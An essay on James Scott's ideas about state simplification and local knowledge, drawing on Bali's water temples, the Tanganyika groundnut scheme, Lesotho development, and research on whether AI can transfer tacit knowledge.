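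Reamer (2024) observes in *Markets and Metis* that Scott hardly develops this claim in the book's main chapters, and Reamer fills in some of the argument himself. Friedrich Hayek admired prices because they condense scattered knowledge into a few numbers. But the price of a box of eggs leaves out how the hens lived and whether the farm polluted a river, which someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can go and check. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist J. Bradford DeLong placed Scott's book in the tradition of Hayek's school despite Scott's doubts about markets.

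Ferguson (2005) thinks Scott conceded too much to this line of criticism. In *Seeing Like an Oil Company*, he argues that global firms in Africa often standardize nothing outside their own sites. Angola was pumping about a million barrels of oil a day, almost all of it offshore, and the government received around $5 billion a year. The industry imported its equipment and most of its skilled workers, who travelled by helicopter between the airport and a guarded compound. Angolans outside the compound were not subject to anyone's grand plan, but this did not help them, and the country ranked 161st out of 173 on the United Nations' index of human development. In Zambia's older copper towns, by contrast, the mining companies had built housing, schools and hospitals for their workers.

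### The problem of choosing failures

Scott set out to explain how "certain schemes" have failed, as his subtitle puts it, so he chose cases that failed. Suppose governments carry out 1,000 schemes, all based on simplified plans, and 50 fail badly. A historian who studies only those 50 will find a simplified plan behind every one, even though 95 percent of the schemes with simplified plans did not fail badly.

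Scott's claim that all four conditions are *necessary* is less vulnerable to this problem, because one disaster that lacked a condition would refute it. But someone has to look for that disaster among cases chosen for other reasons. The most useful comparison would have been Scott's chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge development project in the democratic United States, which he drafted but cut to shorten the book.

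The philosophy blog Understanding Society partly defends Scott's book in *Scott's social imagination* (2010). It treats the book as an interpretation of particular events, which historians can check directly against the evidence, rather than a hypothesis that needs a sample. That defence works for the question of what happened in Dodoma, but not for the question of how dangerous simplified plans usually are.

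Two political scientists found a way to study legibility in countries that nobody had picked for their failures. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, used the accuracy of censuses as a sign of the state's presence. People who do not know their exact age, or census takers who guess it, tend to give round numbers, so too many ages end in 0 or 5. The Myers index measures this:

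M = ½ × the sum of |p − 10| over the ten final digits

Here p is the percentage of people whose age ends in a given digit, adjusted because there are usually fewer people at older ages. M is 0 when all ten digits are equally common. If 20 percent of ages end in 0, 15 percent end in 5 and the other eight digits share the rest equally, M is 15, which means at least 15 percent of people would need a different final digit to make the distribution even.

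In a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang applied such measures to 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012, according to Knowt's study notes, *Lee, Zhang*. They found that states with more accurate censuses collected taxes and provided public services more effectively. Causation could run both ways, since a child who goes to school is more likely to grow up knowing her age. In *Fiscal legibility and state development*, a study of colonial Mexico, Garfias and Sellars (2024) describe the link between legible revenue and central power as typically self-reinforcing.

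Legibility is also not enough to make a state effective. Okunogbe (2025) concludes in *Becoming Legible to the State* that collecting taxes requires both identifying taxpayers and enforcing payment. Ordinary tax-funded services therefore also depend on some coercion, though a tax office that can fine people is very different from a militia that burns their houses.

### Smallpox and a simple goal

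The campaign to eradicate smallpox had a very simple goal of zero cases worldwide. When the World Health Organization stepped up the campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting more than ten million people a year. The strategy relied heavily on mass vaccination, with a target of at least 80 percent of the population.

An average vaccination rate of 80 percent can include places where the disease still spreads. Suppose that each case would infect five others if nobody were immune, that vaccination protects completely, and that people mix only within their own village. If nine equal-sized villages have vaccinated 85 percent of their people and a tenth has vaccinated 35 percent, the average is 80 percent. In the first nine, each case infects 0.75 others (5 × 0.15), and an outbreak dies out. In the tenth, each case infects 3.25 others (5 × 0.65), and the outbreak grows.

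In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report any cases, then vaccinated people around each outbreak and where it was likely to spread next. Transmission stopped within months, although much of the population remained unvaccinated. The eradication campaign adopted this approach elsewhere, and in India its workers went from house to house with pictures of the rash. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

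The goal of the smallpox campaign stayed simple throughout, but its method came to depend on asking villagers who was ill. Smallpox was unusually suited to this approach because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognize, and one vaccination gave long protection. In the last years of the campaign in South Asia, some workers also used force, vaccinating people against their will.

Ghana's campaign against yaws, a disfiguring bacterial infection, was simpler still. Between 1956 and 1963, more than 70 percent of the population received a single injection of penicillin, and infections dropped immediately. Osafo-Kwaako compared children born after the campaign with earlier generations and found that education increased more in the worst-affected districts than in districts with little yaws. Yaws later returned to Ghana, so one round of injections did not remove the need to find the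 remaining cases.

### Simplification without coercion

A census, a tax register or a vaccination target can leave out nearly everything about people's lives and still help them, so simplification alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Tanzania's villages were harmful because officials used a simplified idea of a village to decide where people had to live, and punished those who tried to correct the mistake by leaving. People corrected such plans where they could. Tanzanian farmers neglected the communal fields and worked their own, and shopkeepers in Brasília turned their shops around to face the road.

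This kind of correction requires somebody to notice the problem in time. Nobody coerced the foresters of South Australia, yet the harm from burning debris went largely unnoticed until the second crop of pines grew badly.

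## Can the missing knowledge be written down?

Scott believes that no state could have gathered everything Tanzanian farmers knew about their land. If most of what planners miss can't be put into words, a longer document would have done little to help the people who approved the plans. But the writers who think practical knowledge is hard to pass on give different reasons, which call for different remedies.

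### Polanyi, Oakeshott, Hayek and Scott

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi had earlier worked out that, to stay upright on a bicycle at a given lean, the rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it does not help a beginner.

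The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott was more interested in what rules leave out. A reader can learn every instruction in a cookbook and still cook badly, because the instructions do not include the knack of applying them. Scott quotes him calling such rules "mere abridgements of the activity itself". The knack would still be missing even if the cook could put every rule into words.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against economists who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. He stressed knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. The shipper could easily put this into words, but such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date. Statistics lose them because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality.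 Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users economize without knowing why.

Scott's metis includes something of all three. In one of his examples, Squanto, a Native American, is supposed to have told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule fits in a sentence and works across temperate North America, whereas an almanac's fixed date needs adjusting for latitude and altitude. But Scott suspects that the settlers learned only part of the advice. Native farmers watched a whole sequence of signs, including the return of the red-winged blackbird and the first mayflies, and a careful farmer might have waited if the other signs did not confirm that it was time to plant.

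Another example is a doctor who was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not explain how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks, and eventually they all realized that he was responding to a slight tremor in the patients' eyes. After that, any doctor could learn to look for it. Scott heard this as a story that medical teachers tell, so it may have been embellished, but it shows how knowledge that a person cannot explain may still be written down.

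### What could have gone into a document?

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because people keep it secret, assume that everyone has it, or do not realize that the listener needs it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Scientists can write out the physics, but no rider can calculate fast enough to use it. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living there. A cyclist in traffic, for example, has to know how drivers in that city treat one another, which varies by country and keeps changing. Collins thought that only collective knowledge could not be made explicit by any known method.

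Many of the worst omissions in the earlier cases were relational. Any resident of Velikie Luki could have shown the planners where the swamps were, and Tanzanian villagers knew which sites had no water. A Tigrayan farmer's skill at sowing is partly somatic, so an official could have written down the planting depths but not the whole skill. The street habits that newcomers to Brasília missed were largely collective. An observer could describe many of them, as Holston did, but nobody could have given Costa a complete list.

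Hayek's shipper does not fit any of Collins's groups, because his knowledge isn't tacit. He could tell a planning board about the empty hold, but the ship might sail before the board replied.

### Scott's debt to Hayek

Scott and Hayek both want decisions that depend on local knowledge to stay with the people who have it. DeLong complained that Scott hardly acknowledged this overlap. He counted six references to Hayek in the index of *Seeing Like a State*, none of them to the 1945 essay. He found no references to Ludwig von Mises, who had attacked central planning in 1920. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, suspected Scott feared being taken for a free-market conservative.

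Scott rejected Hayek's conclusion because he thought that a price reduces quality to quantity, which pushes producers towards standard goods, and that in a market "money talks, not people". DeLong was not persuaded. He argued that shoppers buy the hard, bland tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap, and that a firm that tries to turn its workers into automatons usually fails, leaving room for rivals that value workers' skill. He saw practical knowledge throughout modern capitalism, even in the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a bar code.

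DeLong is right about Scott's debt to Hayek, since Scott's central argument is very close to Hayek's and few of his readers would realize it. But one can accept Hayek's account of knowledge and still doubt that markets always use that knowledge well. A rice farmer in Bali needs to know when his neighbours will plant, and he cannot learn that from the price of rice.

### Bali's water temples

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces that they flood with water from rivers and springs and then drain. They belong to associations called subaks, which coordinate their planting through a network of temples. At one temple on the Petanu river, representatives of ten subaks, with 350 hectares of terraces between them, meet once a year to agree on a cropping pattern.

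The timing matters because of pests as well as water, as *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* explains (Lansing and Miller, 2004). If a large enough area lies fallow at the same time, rats and insects lose their habitat, and farmers lose only about 1 percent of the crop to pests. With continual cropping, they can lose more than 50 percent. But fields need the most water at the start of a planting cycle, so if everyone plants at once, there may not be enough.

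In the 1970s the government, advised by consultants from the Asian Development Bank, required farmers to grow two or three crops a year of new high-yielding rice. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali, and the temples no longer controlled the schedule. Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural and irrigation workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and pest outbreaks. Farmers switched to a rice that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus soon overwhelmed it, and the variety that resisted the virus fell to another disease. Output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and pests destroyed nearly the whole crop in some areas.

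Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to synchronized planting, as the bank's final evaluation team later acknowledged. The temples' effect is hard to isolate, because the new varieties also tended to be more vulnerable to pests and farmers were growing more crops each year. But in 1985, while the losses were still happening, a report from the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed them on continuous and uncoordinated planting.

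According to IWMI, an international water research institute, officials paid little attention to Lansing until he and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of the temple system. Until then, official reports had described the system only as a "rice cult".

### Two farmers and two planting dates

Lansing and Miller reduced the problem to a game between an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer, who each choose one of two planting dates. A full harvest counts as 1. If they choose the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop. If they choose different dates, both have enough water, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ.

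| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 1 | 1 − δ | 2 − δ |
| Different dates | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ | 2 − 2ρ |

The upstream farmer always prefers the same date. The downstream farmer prefers it only if he would lose more to pests than to the water shortage, that is, if ρ is greater than δ. But the total harvest is larger with a single date whenever ρ is more than half of δ, because pests harm both farmers and the shortage harms only one.

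Suppose a full harvest is 100 sacks. If both farmers plant at the same time, the upstream farmer harvests all 100, while the downstream farmer loses 40 to the water shortage and harvests 60. If they plant at different times, each loses 50 sacks to pests and harvests 50. Both farmers therefore want the same date and only need someone to name it. A temple can do this without any power to punish, since neither farmer would gain by ignoring the agreed date.

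If pests would destroy only 30 sacks of each farmer's crop, planting apart yields 70 sacks each. Planting together still produces more rice in total, 160 sacks against 140, but the downstream farmer gets only 60 of them, so he prefers to plant apart while his upstream neighbour prefers to plant together. In the game's only equilibrium, both choose their planting dates at random, so they plant together half the time and harvest 150 sacks on average, 85 upstream and 65 downstream. Both can do better if the upstream farmer gives up some water. If he loses 12 sacks by doing so and his neighbour gains 12, they harvest 88 and 72.

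Without such a bargain, worse pests could increase the total harvest. If the threatened loss rises from 30 sacks to 50, the farmers agree on a date and harvest 160 sacks instead of an average of 150. But the downstream farmer gets 60 sacks instead of an average of 65.

To see whether real farmers had these concerns, Lansing and Miller used a 1998 survey that asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Six of the subaks formed pairs in which one got most of its water from the other. Farmers in the upstream subaks worried more about pests, and those downstream worried more about water, as the game would predict.

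### From two farmers to a whole landscape

Lansing and Kremer's model covered 172 subaks on two rivers, with realistic rainfall, crops and pests. After each simulated year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and copied the cropping pattern of whichever had done best. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into schedules that matched those of the real temples. The model's predicted yields correlated at about 0.90 with actual yields over two harvests in 1989. When the researchers reduced pest damage in the model, most of the coordination disappeared.

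Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, simplified the landscape to a grid of 10,000 farms with four possible schedules. They wrote that in the two-farmer game both farmers gain from a common date once ρ exceeds half of δ, but by the payoffs above only the total is sure to gain. The grid has no upstream or downstream. Each farm's harvest is:

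H = 5 − a / (0.1 + p) − b × w

Here p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, and w is the share of *all* farms on that schedule. A higher p reduces pest damage, while a higher w worsens the water shortage. The constants a and b set how serious each problem is. In one simulation they were 0.5 and 9.6.

At the start, farms choose among four schedules at random, so p and w are both about a quarter and a typical harvest is about 1.2. If all of a farm's neighbours adopt its schedule while the region stays evenly divided among the four, p rises to 1, w stays at a quarter, and the harvest rises to about 2.1. If the entire region plants together, w also rises to 1 and the formula gives a negative number, which means the crop fails. The best arrangement is therefore a patchwork of blocks, each with its own schedule.

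The simulated farmers came close to this within ten crop cycles, or about five years, just by copying their most successful neighbour, and no one had to see the whole grid. Copying the majority of neighbours worked too, but copying a random neighbour gave poorer harvests.

Lansing and colleagues then compared the grid with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. In both the grid and the images, doubling the size of a patch roughly halved the number of patches at least that large. The researchers acknowledge that many processes can produce this pattern. The match also requires b to be about 20 times a, and they identified that ratio partly by comparing the model with the images. The images are therefore consistent with their explanation but do not rule out others.

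### What the farmers could have told the planners

The cognitive scientist Mirta Galesic explains the basic trade-off in a few sentences in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, her introduction to Lansing and Kremer's work. Balinese farmers had names for the two ways of managing the water, *kerta masa* for agreed schedules and *tulak sumur* for planting whenever one likes. Part of the system was already written down. Traditional manuscripts mention rice pests, and a Dutch colonial engineer described how farmers took turns when water was short and settled the order at monthly meetings.

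In Collins's terms this was mostly relational knowledge. The planners could have learned it by asking why so many neighbouring fields lay dry at the same time, but apparently none of them did. Probably nobody, including the farmers, knew that neighbours copying one another could bring a whole region close to its largest possible harvest until the models showed it. But the planners needed to know only that farmers had a reason for planting together, and saying so would have added a sentence or two to the plan description.

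The models still leave most decisions to the farmers. In the two-farmer game, both losses are fixed and known in advance, but a real farmer has to guess how bad the pests will be and how much rain will fall. Videotapes of meetings between subaks show that leaders synchronize more when pests are bad and stagger more when rain is scarce. Farmers also bargain over the small canals between their fields and punish members who break an agreement. An official with the formula would still lack this season's values, the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind.

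A planner also cannot assume that the same formula will work elsewhere. On Bali's steep volcanic slopes, groundwater refills a river within a kilometre or two of where farmers have drained it, so small groups of subaks can solve the problem among themselves. On a desert river, irrigation near the source may affect farmers far downstream.

### Can AI learn what people cannot say?

Lansing's account of Bali draws on decades of fieldwork. Machine learning may capture some practical knowledge faster, because it works from examples rather than stated rules. The theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) assumes that know-how in most knowledge work is tacit and that people develop it through repeated observation.

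*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) tested this idea on 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software firm. The firm introduced a chat assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model. During each conversation, it suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. About 1,300 of the agents received it, according to an earlier NBER summary of the research, *The Economics of Generative AI*. Because the firm gave agents access at different times, the economists could compare those who already had the assistant with those who did not.

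The assistant helped agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, and those with two months of experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations declined slightly. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones, which suggests the assistant was spreading the best agents' habits as well as saving typing.

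Some of this knowledge seems to have stayed with the workers. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its advice closely. In the 2025 published version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond report that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the software to learn from. The software could not learn from past conversations how to solve a problem that no agent had solved. The economists also worry about the supply of new solutions, because even the best agents increasingly followed suggestions that slightly lowered the quality of their work.

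The assistant passed on practical knowledge, but it did not write that knowledge down as the syphilis doctor's colleagues did when they described a sign that any student could look for. It suggests good replies, but the firm's managers might still be unable to say what their best agents know. Someone who had to approve a reorganization of the support department could not read that knowledge in a proposal.

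Customer support is also an unusually favourable case, because most of the work is done in text that computers already record. Satellites can record when a Balinese terrace is flooded, but not the bargaining that decided the date.

### Who decides when local knowledge can travel?

If AI can move knowledge from the people on the spot to a head office, Hayek's argument for leaving decisions with them becomes weaker. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop this point in a model of a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. If a manager's knowledge of local tastes cannot be transferred, the business does better when the manager owns the café, because ownership gives the manager more reason to keep learning. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, it is enough for central ownership to do better that:

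λ > 1 + 3α

The number λ measures how much more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés, where 1 means no gain. The number α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better once λ exceeds 1.6.

Headquarters also has to be able to process all the information. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes:

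λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

For 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI that lets headquarters process more information therefore makes centralization more attractive, even if it reveals nothing new about any single café.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a retailer with live sales data may now know more about spare stock than a local shopkeeper does. Spare stock was one of Hayek's examples, and it is the kind of knowledge that computers are most likely to centralize, because people could always state it and only had trouble collecting it in time. Polanyi's and Oakeshott's examples are harder to centralize. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in physical skills, reading faces and rare situations with little data, though they expect these exceptions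 to shrink.

Their early evidence is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These cases show that computers can help large chains centralize, but they do not show that AI has extracted tacit knowledge from local managers.

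In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could move knowledge in the opposite direction, from headquarters to local owners. A franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out many local decisions. With powerful AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. This depends on AI remaining widely available, which Goldfarb expects, partly because 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024.

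Neither argument explains where new local knowledge would come from. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar address this in a 2026 model, which MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes. When people study a problem of their own, they also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An AI agent that recommends a particular investment, or makes it for them, gives them less reason to study. In the model, this can erode shared knowledge until little is left.

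That is a theoretical possibility, and the support agents who kept their gains during outages are some evidence against it. But those agents were still answering customers themselves. If software chose Bali's planting dates and the subaks stopped meeting, farmers would have less reason to compare harvests with their neighbours and might take longer to notice when the dates were wrong.

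## What is lost between the field and the person who approves?

Much of what the Balinese farmers knew could have been written down, and so could the position of the swamps at Velikie Luki. But a written fact still has to reach the person who decides. A field officer reports to a director, the director advises a department, and a civil servant there drafts a paper for the minister. Each shortens what they received. The Tanganyika groundnut scheme, Britain's attempt to turn three million acres of East African bush into peanut fields, left enough records to show where some of the facts were lost.

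March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, called part of this process uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. An officer with a few years of patchy rainfall records may write that rainfall is adequate. This is not a lie, but it leaves out the doubt, and the director cannot tell from it whether the records cover seven years or seventy. Organizations need people to do this, since no minister can read every rain gauge. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever first draws the conclusion, because people higher up can't easily check it.

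The lost doubts also accumulate. Suppose a farming scheme needs enough rain, suitable soil, cheap land clearing, reliable machines and a working port. Five specialists are each 80 percent sure about their own part, but each reports only that it is satisfactory. A planner with five favourable reports will probably call the scheme sound. If the five risks are independent, the chance that everything works is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

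### How 100,000 acres became three million

Britain was short of edible fats after the Second World War. In 1946 Frank Samuel, managing director of the United Africa Company, a subsidiary of the margarine and soap maker Unilever, toured Africa looking for land to grow oil crops. In Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, the director of agriculture told him he could have about 100,000 acres. Rizzo (2006), in *What Was Left of the Groundnut Scheme?*, reports that Samuel took the director's figures for cost and yield per acre and increased the acreage until the harvest would cover the estimated world shortage. The plan he brought to London was for 2.5 million acres.

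The government sent three men to examine the scheme: John Wakefield, a former director of agriculture in Tanganyika, who led the mission; John Rosa of the Colonial Office; and the head of the United Africa Company's own plantation department. They spent nine weeks in Africa, including six surveying land from an aeroplane, and in September 1946 they recommended an even bigger scheme of 3.21 million acres. According to *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme* (Esselborn, 2013), the planners deliberately skipped a pilot project because they thought a small trial could teach them nothing valuable about something so new. The Labour politician Ian Mikardo later compared a pilot to "digging up a single cabbage patch".

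Wakefield and Rosa then spent three months defending their proposals against criticism from other departments. The Ministry of Food made its own calculation with a lower yield and less favourable prices, which raised the estimated cost of a ton of shelled nuts by about 25 percent, from £14 5s. 6d. to £17 18s. Groundnuts were selling for around £40 a ton, so the scheme still looked very profitable.

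In February 1947 the government published the mission's report, along with its decision, in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy. *Government Adoption of the Scheme*, an official account from 1949, quotes the conclusion that the scheme was practicable and "agriculturally sound" and involved no unjustifiable financial risk, "subject to reasonable assumptions". A minister who read only that conclusion would not have learned what the assumptions were, or how little evidence there was for some of them.

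### Rain, soil and roots

Work began at Kongwa, in the dry centre of Tanganyika. Local people called it "the country of perpetual drought", and a missionary had given up farming there in 1878 for lack of water. Esselborn writes that the planning mission chose Kongwa against the governor's explicit advice. The mission seems to have relied mainly on what it saw from the air and on digging up one-fortieth of an acre, about 100 square metres, of an African farmer's groundnut field.

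The choice looks less strange beside the alternatives. Kongwa was close to an existing railway, while the southern site needed a new port and railway. The Tanganyika government had asked the mission to hold off at Urambo, in the west, because a mining project would need the available workers. All three places had an objection to starting at once, and the planners overrode the one about Kongwa's low rainfall. Waiting a year or two would have let them start somewhere wetter, but the ministers wanted fat quickly.

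Accounts of the rainfall evidence conflict. The scheme's scientists wanted an average of at least 20 inches, falling over about five months. Officials later gave an average of 24 inches for 1938–46 at a mission station near Kongwa, which is above that minimum. Esselborn writes that the best available data showed far less rain than groundnuts need, while Rizzo reports that the planners used only seven years of figures, from a wetter place called Mpwapwa. The planners could have consulted more records, since Hansard (1949), the official record of Parliament, lists thirteen stations in the surrounding district that had kept regular records for ten years.

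Even a correct average would have hidden how much rainfall varied over short distances and how likely drought was. In the scheme's first season, one of Kongwa's farming units recorded 23 inches of rain and another only 14.4. Records for the province suggested that one year in seven would be dry. If droughts occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one drought in six seasons is 1 − (6/7)^6, or about 60 percent. Drought came in the second season, when none of the three units received more than 12.6 inches.

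The mission sorted the land into light sandy soils and red loams and noted that the loams contained more clay, but according to Rizzo, nobody analysed the soil in depth before work began. At Kongwa the soil baked so hard in the dry season that ordinary ploughshares wore out within five hours, and the scheme's managers ended up working the land only in the rains. African farmers had always done so, and Europeans had called them lazy for it.

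Clearing the bush was harder still. The mission had estimated the cost at £3 17s. 4d. an acre and suggested hiring firms that already had the machinery. According to a history of the scheme from San José State University, no such firms existed, because nobody had yet worked out how to do the job. Bulldozers could flatten the thorn bush, but they left a mass of rubbery roots underground. By the end of March 1948, only 81 of Kongwa's 289 heavy tractors were fit for use.

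The results were far below the forecasts:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land cleared in 1947 | 150,000 acres | about 5 percent of this |
| Land cleared in total | 3.21 million acres | less than 7 percent of this |
| Groundnuts per acre | 750 lb | 540 lb in 1948 |
| Harvest in 1949 | 227,676 tons | about 2,000 tons |
| Money | £24 million of capital, recovered in two or three years | nearly £36 million written off |

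The 1949 result is a newspaper correspondent's estimate, made during the harvest and reported in New Zealand by NZPA's *Ground-Nut Scheme*. Two months later the minister of food, John Strachey, told Parliament that the crop gathered so far had averaged 245 lb an acre (Hansard, 1949). Over its life the scheme imported more groundnuts as seed than it harvested. In 1950 a working party found that the crops cost six times as much to produce as they were worth, according to History Today's *Britain Abandons the Groundnuts Scheme*. The government abandoned the scheme early the next year.

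The acreage figures made the scheme's progress in clearing bush look greater than it was. Of the 7,500 acres planted at Kongwa in the first season, 4,100 were open grassland that had needed hardly any clearing. In the second year the scheme's managers could report almost 50,000 acres, but perhaps only 13,000 of these were former bush cleared of roots. Employees complained about "political sunflower", which managers sowed mainly to increase the total.

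### What the ministers were told

Specialists had raised several of these problems before the Cabinet approved the scheme. In 1946 Colonial Office agronomists, commenting on Wakefield's paper, said it would be next to impossible to find very large blocks of land uniform enough for machines. The planners' own mission to North America reported that peanut farmers there had fairly small fields and often preferred mules to tractors. Rizzo adds that the managers knew before planting about rosette, an untreatable groundnut disease, which later became so common at Urambo that the authorities banned the crop there for several years. Westcott, in *Imperialism and development*, concludes that the scheme went ahead despite the "gravest doubts" of agriculturalists and economists.

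The doubts reached London, but it is less clear that they reached the Cabinet. Esselborn's evidence shows that the mission had the governor's advice about Kongwa, but it doesn't show that any minister read it. The ministers did know the scheme was risky. Strachey told them in January 1947 that serious difficulties might arise, many of them unforeseeable, and the White Paper mentioned "considerable risks" because nobody had farmed on such a scale in such remote country.

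A general warning like this is honest, but it gives a minister nothing to check. If Strachey had written that the governor considered Kongwa too dry, somebody could have asked for the rainfall records. Uncertainty absorption removed the particular doubts here and left a general one, which a bold government could treat as a normal risk of any large undertaking.

After work started, the managers remained confident for a time despite the evidence. An official review in late 1947 found no more reason to doubt the scheme than a year earlier, although the managers had cleared only a twentieth of the planned land and spent twice the planned amount. Rizzo blames a board of directors in London who could not believe things were going wrong.

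By late 1949 the bad news had reached the Cabinet. The Overseas Food Corporation, the public body that had taken over the scheme, wrote in its confidential *Memorandum on East African Groundnut Scheme* that the results called "the whole basis of the Scheme" into question. In November, Strachey told the Cabinet openly in the Ministry of Food's *The East African Groundnuts Scheme* (1949) that commercial considerations alone could not justify the corporation's plan for the next four years. He asked his colleagues to adopt the plan anyway because of its "wider implications", and the chancellor and the colonial secretary agreed with him.

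This time the approvers had been given the main objection, so better information was evidently not enough to stop the scheme. But by the spring of 1949 the government had already spent £20 million, and a general election was months away. The same objection might have had more effect in 1946, when abandoning the plan would have cost almost nothing.

### Lesotho as the World Bank described it

In the groundnut scheme, facts disappeared between the field and the Cabinet. A description can also mislead when it includes the important fact, if the rest of the text leads the reader away from it. Ferguson criticized a 1975 World Bank report on these grounds in *The anti-politics machine*, his 1990 book on rural development in Lesotho.

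Lesotho is a small country surrounded by South Africa, and much of its population lived on wages that men earned in South African mines. In Ferguson's account, the Bank instead presented it as a traditional peasant society, cut off from the modern economy and held back by old-fashioned farming. *Socio-Economic Structure and Traditional Authorities in Lesotho* attributes 59 percent of income in Thaba Bosiu, an area without especially heavy migration, to migrant labour, 21 percent to other work off the farm, 13 percent to livestock and only 6 percent to crops. The country had also exported large amounts of wheat and maize about seventy-five years earlier, so it had not always been isolated from markets.

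The Bank's picture suited a farming project, and the Bank, with Canadian support, later backed one in the mountain district of Thaba-Tseka. The planners offered technical improvements and better links to markets. One aim was to get people to raise fewer, better cattle and sell them. Ferguson argued that migrants kept cattle largely as savings for the years after they stopped working in the mines, so they had good reason not to sell. Local people also ignored the fences project staff put around grazing land and young trees.

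The Bank openly reported the migration and stated that migrants' earnings were considerably larger than Lesotho's gross domestic product. There was also a reasonable case for investing in farming, because the country could not feed itself and depended heavily on a neighbour it could not control. The income figures from Thaba Bosiu, which is near the capital, may not hold for the mountains.

Yet someone who took the earnings figure seriously would have wondered why better seed should matter much to families who got most of their money from mines. Ferguson thought the Bank had done more than make mistakes. A development agency can pay for roads and seed, but it cannot set wages in South African mines or decide who may live near them. He argued that a report which describes poverty as a technical problem of farming gives such an agency something to do, and ends up "whisking political realities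 out of sight".

One country is not enough to establish this as a general rule. A better test would compare how several agencies, such as a farm lender and a labour organization, describe the same place, to see whether each finds the problem it has the means to treat. Still, the case shows that checking whether a fact appears somewhere in a report is a weak test. The approver also has to see how the fact affects the recommendation.

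### Do readers notice what is missing?

Omissions would do less harm if readers allowed for them. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people do, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

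Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. Their instructions told them that the named categories probably did not cover everything. If these students had allowed properly for the missing branches, they would have moved those failures into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates, including those of professional mechanics who did the same task:

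| Group | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if readers had allowed for the removal | Actual estimate for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The full-tree figures come from separate groups of 93 students and 13 mechanics. On average, the groups with a shortened tree put "other" at 1.8 to 3.6 times the full-tree figure, still less than half of what it should have been. The first group of students moved only 16 percent of the missing failures into "other", and the second group moved 28 percent. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second experiment, people with a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

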